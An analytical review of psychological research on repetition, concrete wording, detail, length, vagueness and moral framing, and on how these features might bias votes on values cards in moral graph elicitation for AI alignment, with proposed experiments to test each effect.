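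Riesthuis and Woods then ran three experiments with 552 participants. In the first two, participants first classified each statement as phrased as a fact or an opinion, and repeating opinions did not make them seem truer. In the third, participants sorted the statements by topic instead, and repetition raised the truth ratings of political opinions by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, the same increase as for facts.

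In the first two experiments, some opinions even seemed less true when repeated if participants had correctly labelled them as opinions. But this comparison excluded repeated opinions that participants had mistaken for facts, and it could not exclude similar new opinions because nobody had labelled those. The remaining repeated opinions may therefore have been the more obviously subjective ones.

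These opinions still differ from values. One of them was "The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime", which someone could believe while opposing the death penalty. A values card mostly lists things to attend to, such as "signs of genuine curiosity", which are neither true nor false. The 2026 meta-analysis excluded studies in which people rated their agreement with a statement instead of its truth, so it doesn't show how repetition affects judgments of values. Voters in moral graph elicitation also know that they are judging values, which may protect them from the effect of repetition, as labelling opinions protected Riesthuis and Woods's participants.

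### Repeated wrongdoing

The closest evidence on moral judgment concerns bad deeds. In seven experiments reported in *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022), 3,301 participants judged a transgression less severely after repeatedly reading the same description of it. In two of these, repetition lowered ratings of how unethical the acts were by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In another, ratings fell between the first and second reading but did not reliably fall further by the sixth.

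In Effron's experiments, only minutes separated the readings. Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested whether the effect also occurs in daily life. For 15 days they texted 607 Americans five headlines a day about corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On day 16, participants rated eight false headlines they had already received and eight they had not. They rated the repeated headlines as more likely to be true, but the acts described in them as less unethical.

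The effect of repetition on moral judgment was about half as large as in the laboratory. According to Pillai and colleagues, it arose mostly because people felt less anger, and partly because the acts seemed less unusual. Each further repetition had a smaller effect. They estimated that each doubling of the number of repetitions raised truth ratings by about one point and lowered unethicality ratings by about half a point.

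Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *True and Moral by Repetition*, found a similar pattern with flattering stereotypes, such as the idea that Italians are family-oriented. Some participants rated how true the stereotypes were, and others rated how wrong it would be to apply them to new members of the social group. Seeing a stereotype once before was enough to change both judgments.

| Material | Truth, new | Truth, repeated | Wrongness, new | Wrongness, repeated |
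|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines about corporate misconduct | 47.3 | 51.1 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| Positive stereotypes | 63.2 | 65.6 | 44.2 | 42.1 |

All the ratings are on scales from 0 to 100. The changes are small, and the average participant still strongly condemned the misconduct.

People can also take repetition as a sign of what others think. If many outlets report a misdeed, readers may infer that it is notorious and condemn it more. The supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* describes two experiments that attributed each showing of a story to a different news outlet or social media user. Participants still condemned repeated acts less, by 1.9 and 3.1 points. Across the whole project, however, the effect was smaller than in Effron's comparable experiments, where repetition was no sign of what others thought. Voters who keep seeing a value might infer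 that many participants hold it, and some would count that in its favour.

### Two predictions for a values card

None of these experiments repeated a value or a moral principle, but they suggest two possible effects. Repeating a value could make it sound truer, which should win it votes, or dull people's reaction to what it warns against, which should lose it votes.

The "Religious Adherence" card could show both effects. One of its items directs attention to the consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs. A reader who sees the card again may find it more convincing but worry less about those consequences. If the two effects cancelled out, repetition would appear to have no effect in an experiment that measured only votes.

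The "Igniting Curiosity" card contains no warning, so dulled alarm should not affect it. An experiment could repeat cards with and without warnings. If only the cards without warnings gained votes, that would suggest that dulled alarm had offset the gain from repetition for the others. Separate groups could also rate how sound a value seems and how bad it would be to neglect it, much as Mattavelli and colleagues separated truth from wrongness. These studies leave open whether admiration fades with repetition as anger does. If it does, the curiosity card's image of eyes lighting up with interest would also lose some of its appeal.

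### Where the repetition comes from

The interview filters out the crudest slogans participants bring, but milder stock phrases get through. In the abortion case, the religious branch of the graph ended in a winning card called "Faith-anchored personal growth". "Personal growth" also appears in the model's text for the move from discipline to curiosity, as part of what the person had wanted all along. Most Americans have presumably heard the phrase many times, so reading it once more should have little effect, but a value in less familiar words may start at a disadvantage.

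The model also reuses phrases across cards. Three of the cards in Klingefjord and colleagues' paper, "Honest Exchange", "Embodied Authenticity" and "Igniting Curiosity", have an item that begins with "opportunities". A phrase that appears on both cards in a pair should favour neither. Stump and colleagues cite a finding that the illusory truth effect appears only when people judge familiar and unfamiliar material together, so the risk is greatest when people compare a card full of stock phrases with one that has unusual wording.

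The system can also show some cards more often than others. In a secondary step of the 2024 case study, participants chose which of six cards would be wise to apply to the question they had picked. The software started with the 12 cards with the most votes per showing and the 12 newest, then selected the six closest to the participant's own value. Participants voted separately on transition stories, which the software chose by closeness alone.

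Ranking cards by votes per showing stops a card from rising just because many people have seen it, but it favours cards that get lucky early. Participants chose a card in about 38% of showings. If 85 cards all had exactly that chance of being chosen, about six would get at least four votes in their first five showings by luck alone. Those six would rank high and keep appearing, while equally good cards with a poor start could disappear once they were no longer new.

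The illusory truth effect requires the same person to see a card, or its message, at least twice, so this kind of unequal exposure does not produce it when each person sees the card only once. Repetition could still happen in the case study, because both steps favoured cards close to the participant's own value. Participants also read their own card, or the standard card that replaced it, when they approved it. If that card then appeared in a story, they might favour it because it was familiar or because it was theirs.

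Repetition within a session probably has only a modest effect, because participants judge each card as they see it, and judging early whether a factual statement is true greatly weakens the effect of repeating it. However, someone who has already called a card wise may want to stay consistent, which could favour the card even if familiarity has no effect.

### Checking for an effect

The software already counted how often it showed each card, since it ranked cards by votes per showing. To detect repetition, it would also need to log which cards each participant saw, in what order and at which step. The log should include the text of the interview and the stories, because a participant can see a phrase there before it appears on a card.

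With such a log, researchers could compare how participants vote when they first see a card and when they see it again, but the comparison could easily mislead them. People who see a card twice tend to hold a value similar to it, so they may have favoured it from the start. Conversely, a card that gets four votes in its first five showings by luck will probably do worse afterwards, which could look as if voters had grown tired of it.

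Randomising which cards recur avoids both problems. Pillai and colleagues rotated their headlines through 16 schedules, so that each headline was new for some participants and repeated for others. In a version for values cards, participants could first sort a few cards by topic, which would not require them to evaluate the cards. They would then vote on pairs of cards, with random assignment determining whether they had already seen card A, card B or neither.

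If seeing a card beforehand raises its share of the vote by five points, the share for B would be ten points higher among people who had seen B than among those who had seen A. In a roughly even vote, researchers would need about 390 votes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, or somewhat more if each person votes several times. The case study could have collected up to 1,500 votes, so a test of this size is feasible. Some participants should vote a week later, because the protection they gained by judging a card when they first saw it may have worn off by then.

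Researchers can't randomise what people heard before the study, but they can ask a separate group how familiar the phrases on each card are. Better results for familiar cards would not be enough to show that familiarity helped, since people may repeat a phrase because they find the value behind it wise. A simpler remedy for the side step would be to reserve some of the six places for cards drawn at random, so that a card that does badly early on by chance can still be selected.

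## Specific detail and length

One description can be more detailed than another because it uses more concrete words, lists more things or runs longer. Any of these could win votes for a value without giving people a reason to think it wise. But detail is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than print or rhyme, because it can make clear what someone with the value would do. When it does, it is part of the value's content, and voters are right to consider it.

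### Concrete wording

Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that people find a statement more believable when it is worded concretely. In their experiment, "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" seemed truer to participants than "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens", though both are false because Lessing wrote the play. Their explanation was that "wrote", unlike "is by", brings to mind an action people could picture and check. The standardised effect was 0.48, and researchers studying political persuasion and eyewitness testimony later built on the finding.

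The experiment had only 46 participants. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated it with the original 52 statements and advice from one of the original researchers. They analysed answers from 246 people in classrooms and 220 online. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), concrete statements averaged 3.57 in the classroom and abstract ones 3.54. Online, the averages were 3.66 and 3.63. The standardised effects were 0.08 and 0.11, and neither was statistically significant.

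These results are fairly strong evidence that a more concrete verb does little to make a statement more believable. The two versions of each statement were about equally long and used equally common words, so little else differed between them. But that also makes the change subtle. The Curiosity and Discipline cards differ much more in concreteness, with eyes that light up on the first and "strategies for instilling discipline" on the second.

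Some studies of other judgments do favour concrete wording. *An inconclusive study comparing the effect of concrete and abstract descriptions* describes an experiment by Geschke and colleagues in which participants read about Bruni, a 74-year-old amateur triathlete. Those who read that she works out regularly thought her fitter, and more likely to do things like enter a bicycle race, than those who read that she is athletic. This is relevant because voters on a moral graph also judge a person from a few lines of text. However, working out regularly is evidence of fitness, so the concrete version gave readers a better reason for their conclusion as well as a clearer picture. The later paper's own test was inconclusive.

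In *When it Pays to be Clear*, van Horen, Wänke and Mussweiler report four studies that compared advertisements with similar content. They found that concrete wording made products more appealing to people who felt uncertain. Voters who can't decide between two values may be uncertain in a similar way. If so, concrete wording would matter most in close votes. This is a guess, because finding a product appealing is very different from finding a value wise.

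### Details that fit the picture

Extra detail can also make a description more convincing when it should make it less convincing. In the classic demonstration, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second.

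Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The chance that two things are both true is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and an 80% chance that she is a feminist if she is a bank teller, the chance of both is 4%. Each added detail can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged.

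Tversky and Kahneman argued that people answer by resemblance. Linda seems like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so mentioning feminism improves the match. When the researchers dropped the character sketch and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone gave the correct order.

Misreading seems to explain only part of the original result. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman changed the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error became less common, but 57% still rated the detailed option as more likely. When students had to choose which option to bet on, 56% chose the detailed one.

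People make the same mistake when they see only one version. Some students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake. Professional forecasters put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Other forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%. In both cases the extra detail supplied a cause, which made the outcome easier to imagine.

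People can prefer the longer of two values cards without breaking any law of probability, because a card makes no prediction. Adding an item can also make a value better. But someone who adopts a value takes on every item on its card, and each added item could be a mistake. If voters judge cards as the students judged Linda, an item that fits the rest will make the card more convincing, even if there is no reason to think the item wise. The role models on the Discipline card fit the inspiring examples listed just above them, and that may be enough to win them approval.

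Judging by fit would also put some good values at a disadvantage. Tversky and Kahneman also described a man named Bill, who was intelligent but unimaginative and generally lifeless. People thought the statement that he was bored by music and played jazz for a hobby was less probable than either half of it alone. That answer is correct, but it suggests that clashing details make a description less convincing. A card for a value that balances honesty with tact has to include conflicting items, so voters might find it less coherent than a card about honesty alone.

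### Breaking a category into items

A list can make something seem weightier than a single phrase that covers the same ground. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. In their theory, the judged probability that hypothesis H is true, and not its alternative A, is

s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s stands for how much support a person sees for a description. Replacing "an accident" with "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" usually raises s, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. It may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make familiar ones more prominent.

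In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the idea on 59 hospital doctors. The doctors read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen and divided 100% among possible diagnoses. Half had three options: gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same three options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

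| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Everything except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy | 50% | 69% |

The bottom row covers the same illnesses in both columns. Doctors who saw the short list thought these illnesses were as likely as the two named diagnoses together (50 to 50). Those who saw the long list thought they were more than twice as likely (69 to 31). In the formula, if support for the two named diagnoses stayed the same, naming three more illnesses multiplied the support for everything else by about 2.2.

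Unpacking can affect decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with fever and a headache, for whom many diagnoses were possible. One version mentioned only sinusitis as an example, and the other mentioned sinusitis and four more serious conditions. With the short version, 20% of students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% with the long one.

To decide whether one value is wiser than another, voters have to judge whether it takes care of everything the other was for. A card that lists several things to attend to may seem to take care of more than a one-line principle that implies the same things. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, and the fixed format of values cards partly achieves this.

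The effect depends on which items are on the list. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples of a category did not change its judged probability, while listing unusual ones lowered it. They think people interpret a category through its typical members. Listing unusual examples may lead people to think about those instead. By this reasoning, the role models on the Discipline card should add little weight, because readers would expect them. An item about cold showers might make discipline seem a narrower and odder value than it is.

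### Why vague principles do well

Vague wording has advantages too. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public voted on principles for a chatbot, using an online platform that identifies statements with support across different groups. Klingefjord and colleagues list some that did well, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". One principle in the resulting constitution was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Klingefjord and colleagues were promoting a rival method and picked these examples to make a point, so the list is probably not typical. They also quote more definite statements, such as that the AI should not give advice.

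Still, such a vote would plausibly favour vague statements. Klingefjord and colleagues show that "honesty" can stand for at least three values. Someone with the value they call "Epistemic Humility" attends to the limits of the evidence, someone with "Honest Exchange" attends to how the other person might misunderstand, and someone with "Embodied Authenticity" attends to whether the words feel true. If a third of voters hold each value and approve only of statements that express their own, each specific description gets a third of the vote. "The AI should be honest" gets everyone's vote because each voter reads their own value into it. The voters appear to agree, but they might disagree about almost any actual reply.

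People do the same with descriptions of themselves. In the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what they believed were individual personality profiles, but every student received the same general remarks, such as that they needed to be liked. On average, they rated the profile's accuracy above 4 out of 5. The students were judging whether a description was true of them, and flattery probably raised their ratings. A broadly worded value might benefit similarly if voters judge whether they recognise it, which is easier than judging whether it is wise.

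Abstract words may also make a speaker seem more authoritative. *Using abstract language signals power* (2014) argues that people infer power from abstract language because powerful people tend to think more abstractly. Power is different from wisdom, but voters who think wise people see the big picture could infer wisdom from abstract language in a similar way.

Values cards may have some of this problem too. Klingefjord and colleagues claim that attentional policies are never vague, and "signs of genuine curiosity" is certainly more definite than "the right thing", but one of their results raises a doubt. When participants picked cards that would be wise to apply to their chosen question, they picked cards written for that question 38.2% of the times they were shown, and cards written for the other two questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the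 cards generalise to new situations. Many cards may also have been broad enough for participants to read their own concerns into them. The software had also selected cards close to each participant's own value, which would make cards from all three questions seem relevant.

Whether vagueness helps probably depends on how people vote. Someone who approves or rejects statements one at a time has little reason to object to a vague one. Its weakness becomes clearer when a voter has to apply it. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation about a boy who doesn't want to take the Ritalin his doctor has prescribed. When the model Claude 2.1 was asked to pick the most relevant principle from its constitution, it at one point chose one about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security". A reader could use this principle to argue that the boy should be free to refuse the drug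 or that he should be made to take it.

To build a moral graph, voters compare two values in a stated context, which should encourage them to think about cases of that kind. A one-line principle would therefore probably do worse against a good values card there than in a vote on single statements, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Length, lists and bold type

Readers who don't want to examine a text closely can judge it by its length. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe this as a rule of thumb that makes long messages more persuasive than short ones. They cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in which people who seemed to rely on such rules agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three. The quality of arguments should matter less to these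 readers, because noticing it takes careful thought.

An earlier experiment had a different result. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people either two or six arguments. Six arguments changed opinions more than two only among participants who expected to discuss the topic at a later session and so had a reason to pay attention. Perhaps the less attentive readers relied on an easier cue, since Chaiken also varied how likable the author was. The attentive readers may have found more good reasons in the longer message. Extra arguments add content, so neither experiment shows the effect of length alone.

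Voters on a moral graph could be like either group. They chose a question that presumably interests them, and the cards they see are close to their own value. But they are also paid, and typically spend about 15 minutes on the whole process.

More recent evidence comes from people who compare answers by AI models. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. They had six language models judge the same pairs of answers and looked for features that people and models weighed differently. They did the same with 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, a test where people had rated each answer on a five-point scale.

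On both tests, people favoured longer answers more than all six models did. For GPT-4.1, the Chatbot Arena coefficient for length was −0.54. With people's preference between two answers held fixed, lengthening the second by one standard deviation relative to the first would lower GPT-4.1's chance of choosing it from 50% to about 37%. The gap between people and the model was larger for the other five models. On Chatbot Arena, people also favoured creative and engaging answers more than the models did, and bold text less. On BigGen Bench, some models favoured answers with more structural elements more than people did.

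These figures don't show how much people like length, because they only measure differences between people and models. People might be indifferent to length while the models dislike it. Maia Polo and colleagues also didn't change the length of any answer, so the longer answers may have contained more useful material that users noticed and the models missed. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues had concluded that AI judges strongly prefer long answers, and they introduced a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that corrects for this preference. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to method, because their study compared individual answers while Dubois and colleagues compared overall scores.

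When Maia Polo and colleagues analyzed technical questions separately, the differences between people and models were no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample may explain this. But it would make sense for length and style to matter more when there is no correct answer to check, as with most questions about what is wise.

Values cards are far shorter than most AI answers and differ less in length. The Discipline card has one more item than the Curiosity card, but the lists contain 25 and 24 words, so a voter would see a difference only by counting items. The "Epistemic Humility" card also has four items, but they contain 46 words. An experiment on length therefore has to vary the number of items and the number of words separately.

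The Discipline card had an extra item, but participants still agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity could be a gain in wisdom. This is only one pair, and the extra item could have given Discipline a small advantage that other differences outweighed.

### Detail that changes what a person does

Voters would be right to prefer some detailed cards for their content alone. A value can count as wiser than another because it clarifies what mattered about the other and so makes it unnecessary. Clarifying often means being more specific. For example, a participant in the case study who cared about freedom ended up with the question of whether one can encourage a person to choose "without imposing any other agenda". Someone who has learned to ask that question may get little further help from the word "freedom". Researchers who removed every advantage of detailed cards as a bias would also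 remove part of what the method is meant to find.

But by this definition, detail alone does not make a value wiser. "Embodied Authenticity" is much more specific than "be honest", yet someone who attended only to whether their words felt true could sincerely repeat a false rumour. They would need another value to make them check the evidence. A specific value can also be misguided, and then it does more harm than a vague one because people know exactly how to follow it.

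What matters is whether a detail narrows what a person should do or only decorates the description. A detail narrows if there is some situation in which a person who follows the card would act differently without it. By this standard, the most vivid phrase on the Curiosity card does very little. A chatbot that only reads text cannot see anyone's eyes light up, and the next item already covers other signs of curiosity. Some other items are easier to defend:

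| Item | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Openings for the other person to share what they know ("Honest Exchange") | The speaker asks for the other person's view as well as giving their own |
| Doubts due to the limits of one's methods ("Epistemic Humility") | The speaker mentions weaknesses in the evidence |
| The humility that comes from acknowledging the limits of one's understanding ("Epistemic Humility") | Very little, since it mostly repeats the title |
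| Role models who embody discipline ("Inspiring Discipline") | A little, since the examples may now be people the child could admire |

People will disagree about some of these. Klingefjord and colleagues might reply that the feeling of humility helps make the value worth living by, and so belongs on the card. That may be true for a person, but it is less clear how including it would help anyone choose between two chatbot replies.

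Researchers could settle many such cases by showing people a card and two possible replies to the same user, then asking which reply fits the card better. Suppose readers of the Discipline card split evenly between a reply that suggests a timetable and one that tells the story of an athlete the boy admires. If 80% choose the athlete's story once the card includes role models, the item has narrowed which replies fit the card. If the split stays even but the card still gets more votes for wisdom with the item, the item probably helped only as decoration. The test needs replies to several different users, because an item that makes no difference for a boy who won't do his homework may matter a great deal for one who has just failed an exam.

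## Different wordings of the same moral content

When rewording a value changes how people judge it but leaves its content the same, or seems to, psychologists call the change a framing effect. Researchers use the term in two senses. Strict framing compares logically equivalent descriptions, so anyone who accepts one must accept the other. Loose framing compares descriptions that stress different aspects of an issue, as when one speaker defends a tax as fair and another as patriotic.

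Only strict framing, in which the descriptions are equivalent, proves a presentation effect by itself, because any difference in people's responses must come from the presentation. When the descriptions differ in emphasis, people may be responding to a new reason. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a study of language models, similarly argues that different answers to two paraphrases don't indicate failure if readers could legitimately interpret the paraphrases differently.

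### Equivalent descriptions

The standard example is a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The choice was the same, because saving 200 out of 600 means 400 die. But 72% favoured the first programme when the description mentioned lives saved, and only 22% when it mentioned deaths.

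Some researchers doubt that even these descriptions are equivalent. David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, which would make the participants' answers sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, doubt that this explains their own results with such problems. Their participants answered two problems, one in each wording, and the wording of the first influenced their answer to the second. That influence would not be expected if the effect came only from how people interpret each sentence.

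Moral framing experiments also vary other things. The shark example below comes from Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

| What changes | Example | When the framing is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved or lost | Making a noise to divert a shark will result in five swimmers "being saved" or a fisherman "being killed" | When both versions of the story give both outcomes, as here |
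| Acting or allowing | By switching off a ventilator, a doctor "ends a patient's life" or "lets the patient die" | When the doctor does the same thing in both versions |
| Order of cases | People judge diverting a trolley before or after they judge pushing a man in front of it | When each case has the same text in both orders |
| Approving or disapproving label | An employee who reports a colleague's theft is "honest" or "disloyal" | Rarely, because each label already contains a verdict |

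Many experiments on causing harm versus allowing it change the facts as well as the wording. Snatching a life preserver from a drowning person is a different act from failing to offer one's own, so judging the two differently is not a framing effect.

Values cards make strict framing even harder. Suppose one card lists "PROMISES I have kept" and another lists "PROMISES I have broken" in its place. Anyone who knows how many promises they made can work out one number from the other. But dwelling on broken promises is different from dwelling on kept ones, so two attentional policies can express different values even when they concern the same facts. A title is easier to test because researchers can change it without changing the card's items.

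### How much the wording matters

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description of a moral problem, such as one in terms of lives saved, with a negative description of the same problem. When separate groups read the two versions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations.

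The true effect is probably smaller. Small studies with weak effects were missing from the published record, and many results only just reached statistical significance. After a correction that added 93 hypothetical missing studies, the estimate fell to 0.22. By the calculation used above for print and repetition, a shift of 0.22 would raise a card's share of the vote from 50% to about 59%, and a shift of 0.50 would raise it to 69%. There seems to be no later meta-analysis of strict framing in moral judgment.

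The analysis covered a narrow range of problems. Of about 240 effects, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from variants with a different number of lives at stake or a different catastrophe. Only 25 came from problems in which nobody's life was at risk. Their average, 0.43 before any correction, was not significantly different from the 0.51 for the rest. This gives some reason to apply the result to everyday values, but 25 effects are not many. The original disease problem also asks which programme people favour, and someone can favour one programme without thinking the other is wrong or less wise.

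The wording of the question can matter as well as the wording of the case. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people judged whether acts in 15 stories were wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy. They were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. According to *It's not right but it's permitted*, the choice of word explained only about 2% of the variation in answers. Some difference is reasonable, since "forbidden" and "wrong" mean different things. Similarly, asking which value is "wiser" rather than "better" could produce a somewhat different moral graph without anyone making a mistake.

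Moral judgments can reverse depending on whether people judge two acts together or separately. *Moral preference reversals* reports that people who rated acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. People who compared the two acts side by side thought the indirect killing was worse. People probably give more weight to the number of lives saved when they can compare it with another number. Voters in moral graph elicitation see two cards together, so results from people who rated one description at a time may not apply to them.

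### Philosophers and reflection

People trained in philosophy also show such effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the problem described deaths and 32% when it described lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%.

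The order of cases also affected judgments. Participants rated the decision to divert the runaway trolley, here a boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average was 3.2 when this case came first, and 4.2 when participants had just judged whether to push or drop someone into the boxcar's path. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took almost twice as long, but the effects of wording and order were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the topic or already had a stable opinion. Asking voters to look past a card's wording would therefore probably have little effect.

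The evidence on general principles, which resemble values more than single cases do, is mixed. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the order of the cases changed how many philosophers endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The 2015 study did not reproduce this effect, but it did find that the choice of example affected philosophers' views on another principle. Of those who had read about dropping a man through a trapdoor, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than doing it impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing him. If an example can shift philosophers' views on a principle, the example in a transition story might also affect how voters see a value.

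Horvath and Wiegmann later tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Taken together, the frames influenced both, with no significant difference between the groups. The disease-type problem had the largest effect. Calling the outcome of the shark story a killing instead of a rescue significantly changed laypeople's judgments but not philosophers'. In the comments below the article, a reader suggested that "killed" might make people imagine that the man on the pier intends to kill. Horvath and Wiegmann replied that nothing in the story suggests this. But if laypeople did imagine it, the word changed how they understood the story, and a word on a values card could do the same.

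### Appeals to what the audience already values

The social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer are known for studying moral reframing, a loose kind of framing in which a speaker argues for a position in terms of the audience's own moral values. For instance, they might tell American conservatives that protecting the environment keeps the country's land pure.

Recent evidence on this is mixed. In *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, Wolsko and colleagues (2016) studied environmental appeals based on conservative values. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated the work in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, and such appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in either of two studies.

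A much larger project, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. The successful ones shifted attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The appeal to purity raised concern about climate change the most, by about 2.5 points, but the messages had similar effects on supporters of both parties. So the purity message seems to work, though perhaps not for the reason proposed in the theory of moral reframing.

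Some evidence also supports the technique. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes a different test, which covered 17 interventions. One presented climate action as protecting the "purity and sanctity" of the land, and it motivated Republicans to take financial steps such as donating. Another, which told people that collective action works and feels good, did too.

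*Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) may explain some of the inconsistency. In three experiments with 3,455 people, most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's actual top value helped modestly, while messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives. A researcher who assumes all conservatives care most about purity will get a mix of both results.

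None of this proves a presentation effect, because someone who cares about purity and learns that pollution violates it has gained a reason to oppose pollution. But the backfiring suggests that a values card written in one group's moral vocabulary might put off voters who would have accepted the same attentional policies in other words.

### Most judgments stay the same

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the authors of the 2021 meta-analysis, thinks that framing effects undermine moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in steps:

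1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where these are unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions are not justified without such support.

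The second step relies on consistency. If someone would call an act wrong under one description and right under an equivalent one, they must be mistaken in one case, even if nobody can say which.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but argues that the second is too strong, because framing makes a judgment unreliable only if it is likely to have decided that judgment. Suppose that 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% under another. Then about 70% would have answered differently under the other frame, and such judgments would be unreliable. But in the studies she collected, the average difference was only about 20 percentage points, so about 80% of people would have given the same answer either way. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of too much error was a 45% chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton also expects framing to matter less where people have strong opinions, such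 as about abortion decisions.

Her figure of 80% is weak evidence about wording, however, because nearly all the effects she collected come from changing the order of cases. She left out the disease problem because choosing a programme is not the same as judging it morally. The only changes of wording in her collection replace a character called Jim or John with "you", and she argues that this can be morally relevant.

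The calculation can also miss an effect that moves people in opposite directions. In one of the studies she lists, participants read about a man who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. When the story was about "you" instead of "Jim", the share of non-philosophers who thought he was obliged to shoot fell from 53% to 19%, while among philosophers it rose from 9% to 36%. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the share would have fallen only from 31% to about 28%. Horvath and Wiegmann found no clear effect of this kind in either group, so the original result may have been a fluke, but it still shows how an average can hide changes.

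Researchers have to show both versions to the same people to see how many individuals change their judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change how strongly people hold a verdict even if the verdict stays the same. People rely on that strength when they weigh one value against another.

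Demaree-Cotton's reply may successfully defend ordinary moral beliefs without protecting a moral graph, because a graph records majorities. The table shows how a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, the corrected estimate from the meta-analysis, would change support for a value A among 15 voters, assuming they all answer yes or no.

| Support for A, favourable wording | Support for A, unfavourable wording | Chance that A wins, favourable | Chance that A wins, unfavourable |
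|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | over 99% | 97% |
| 65% | 57% | 89% | 71% |
| 54% | 45% | 62% | 35% |

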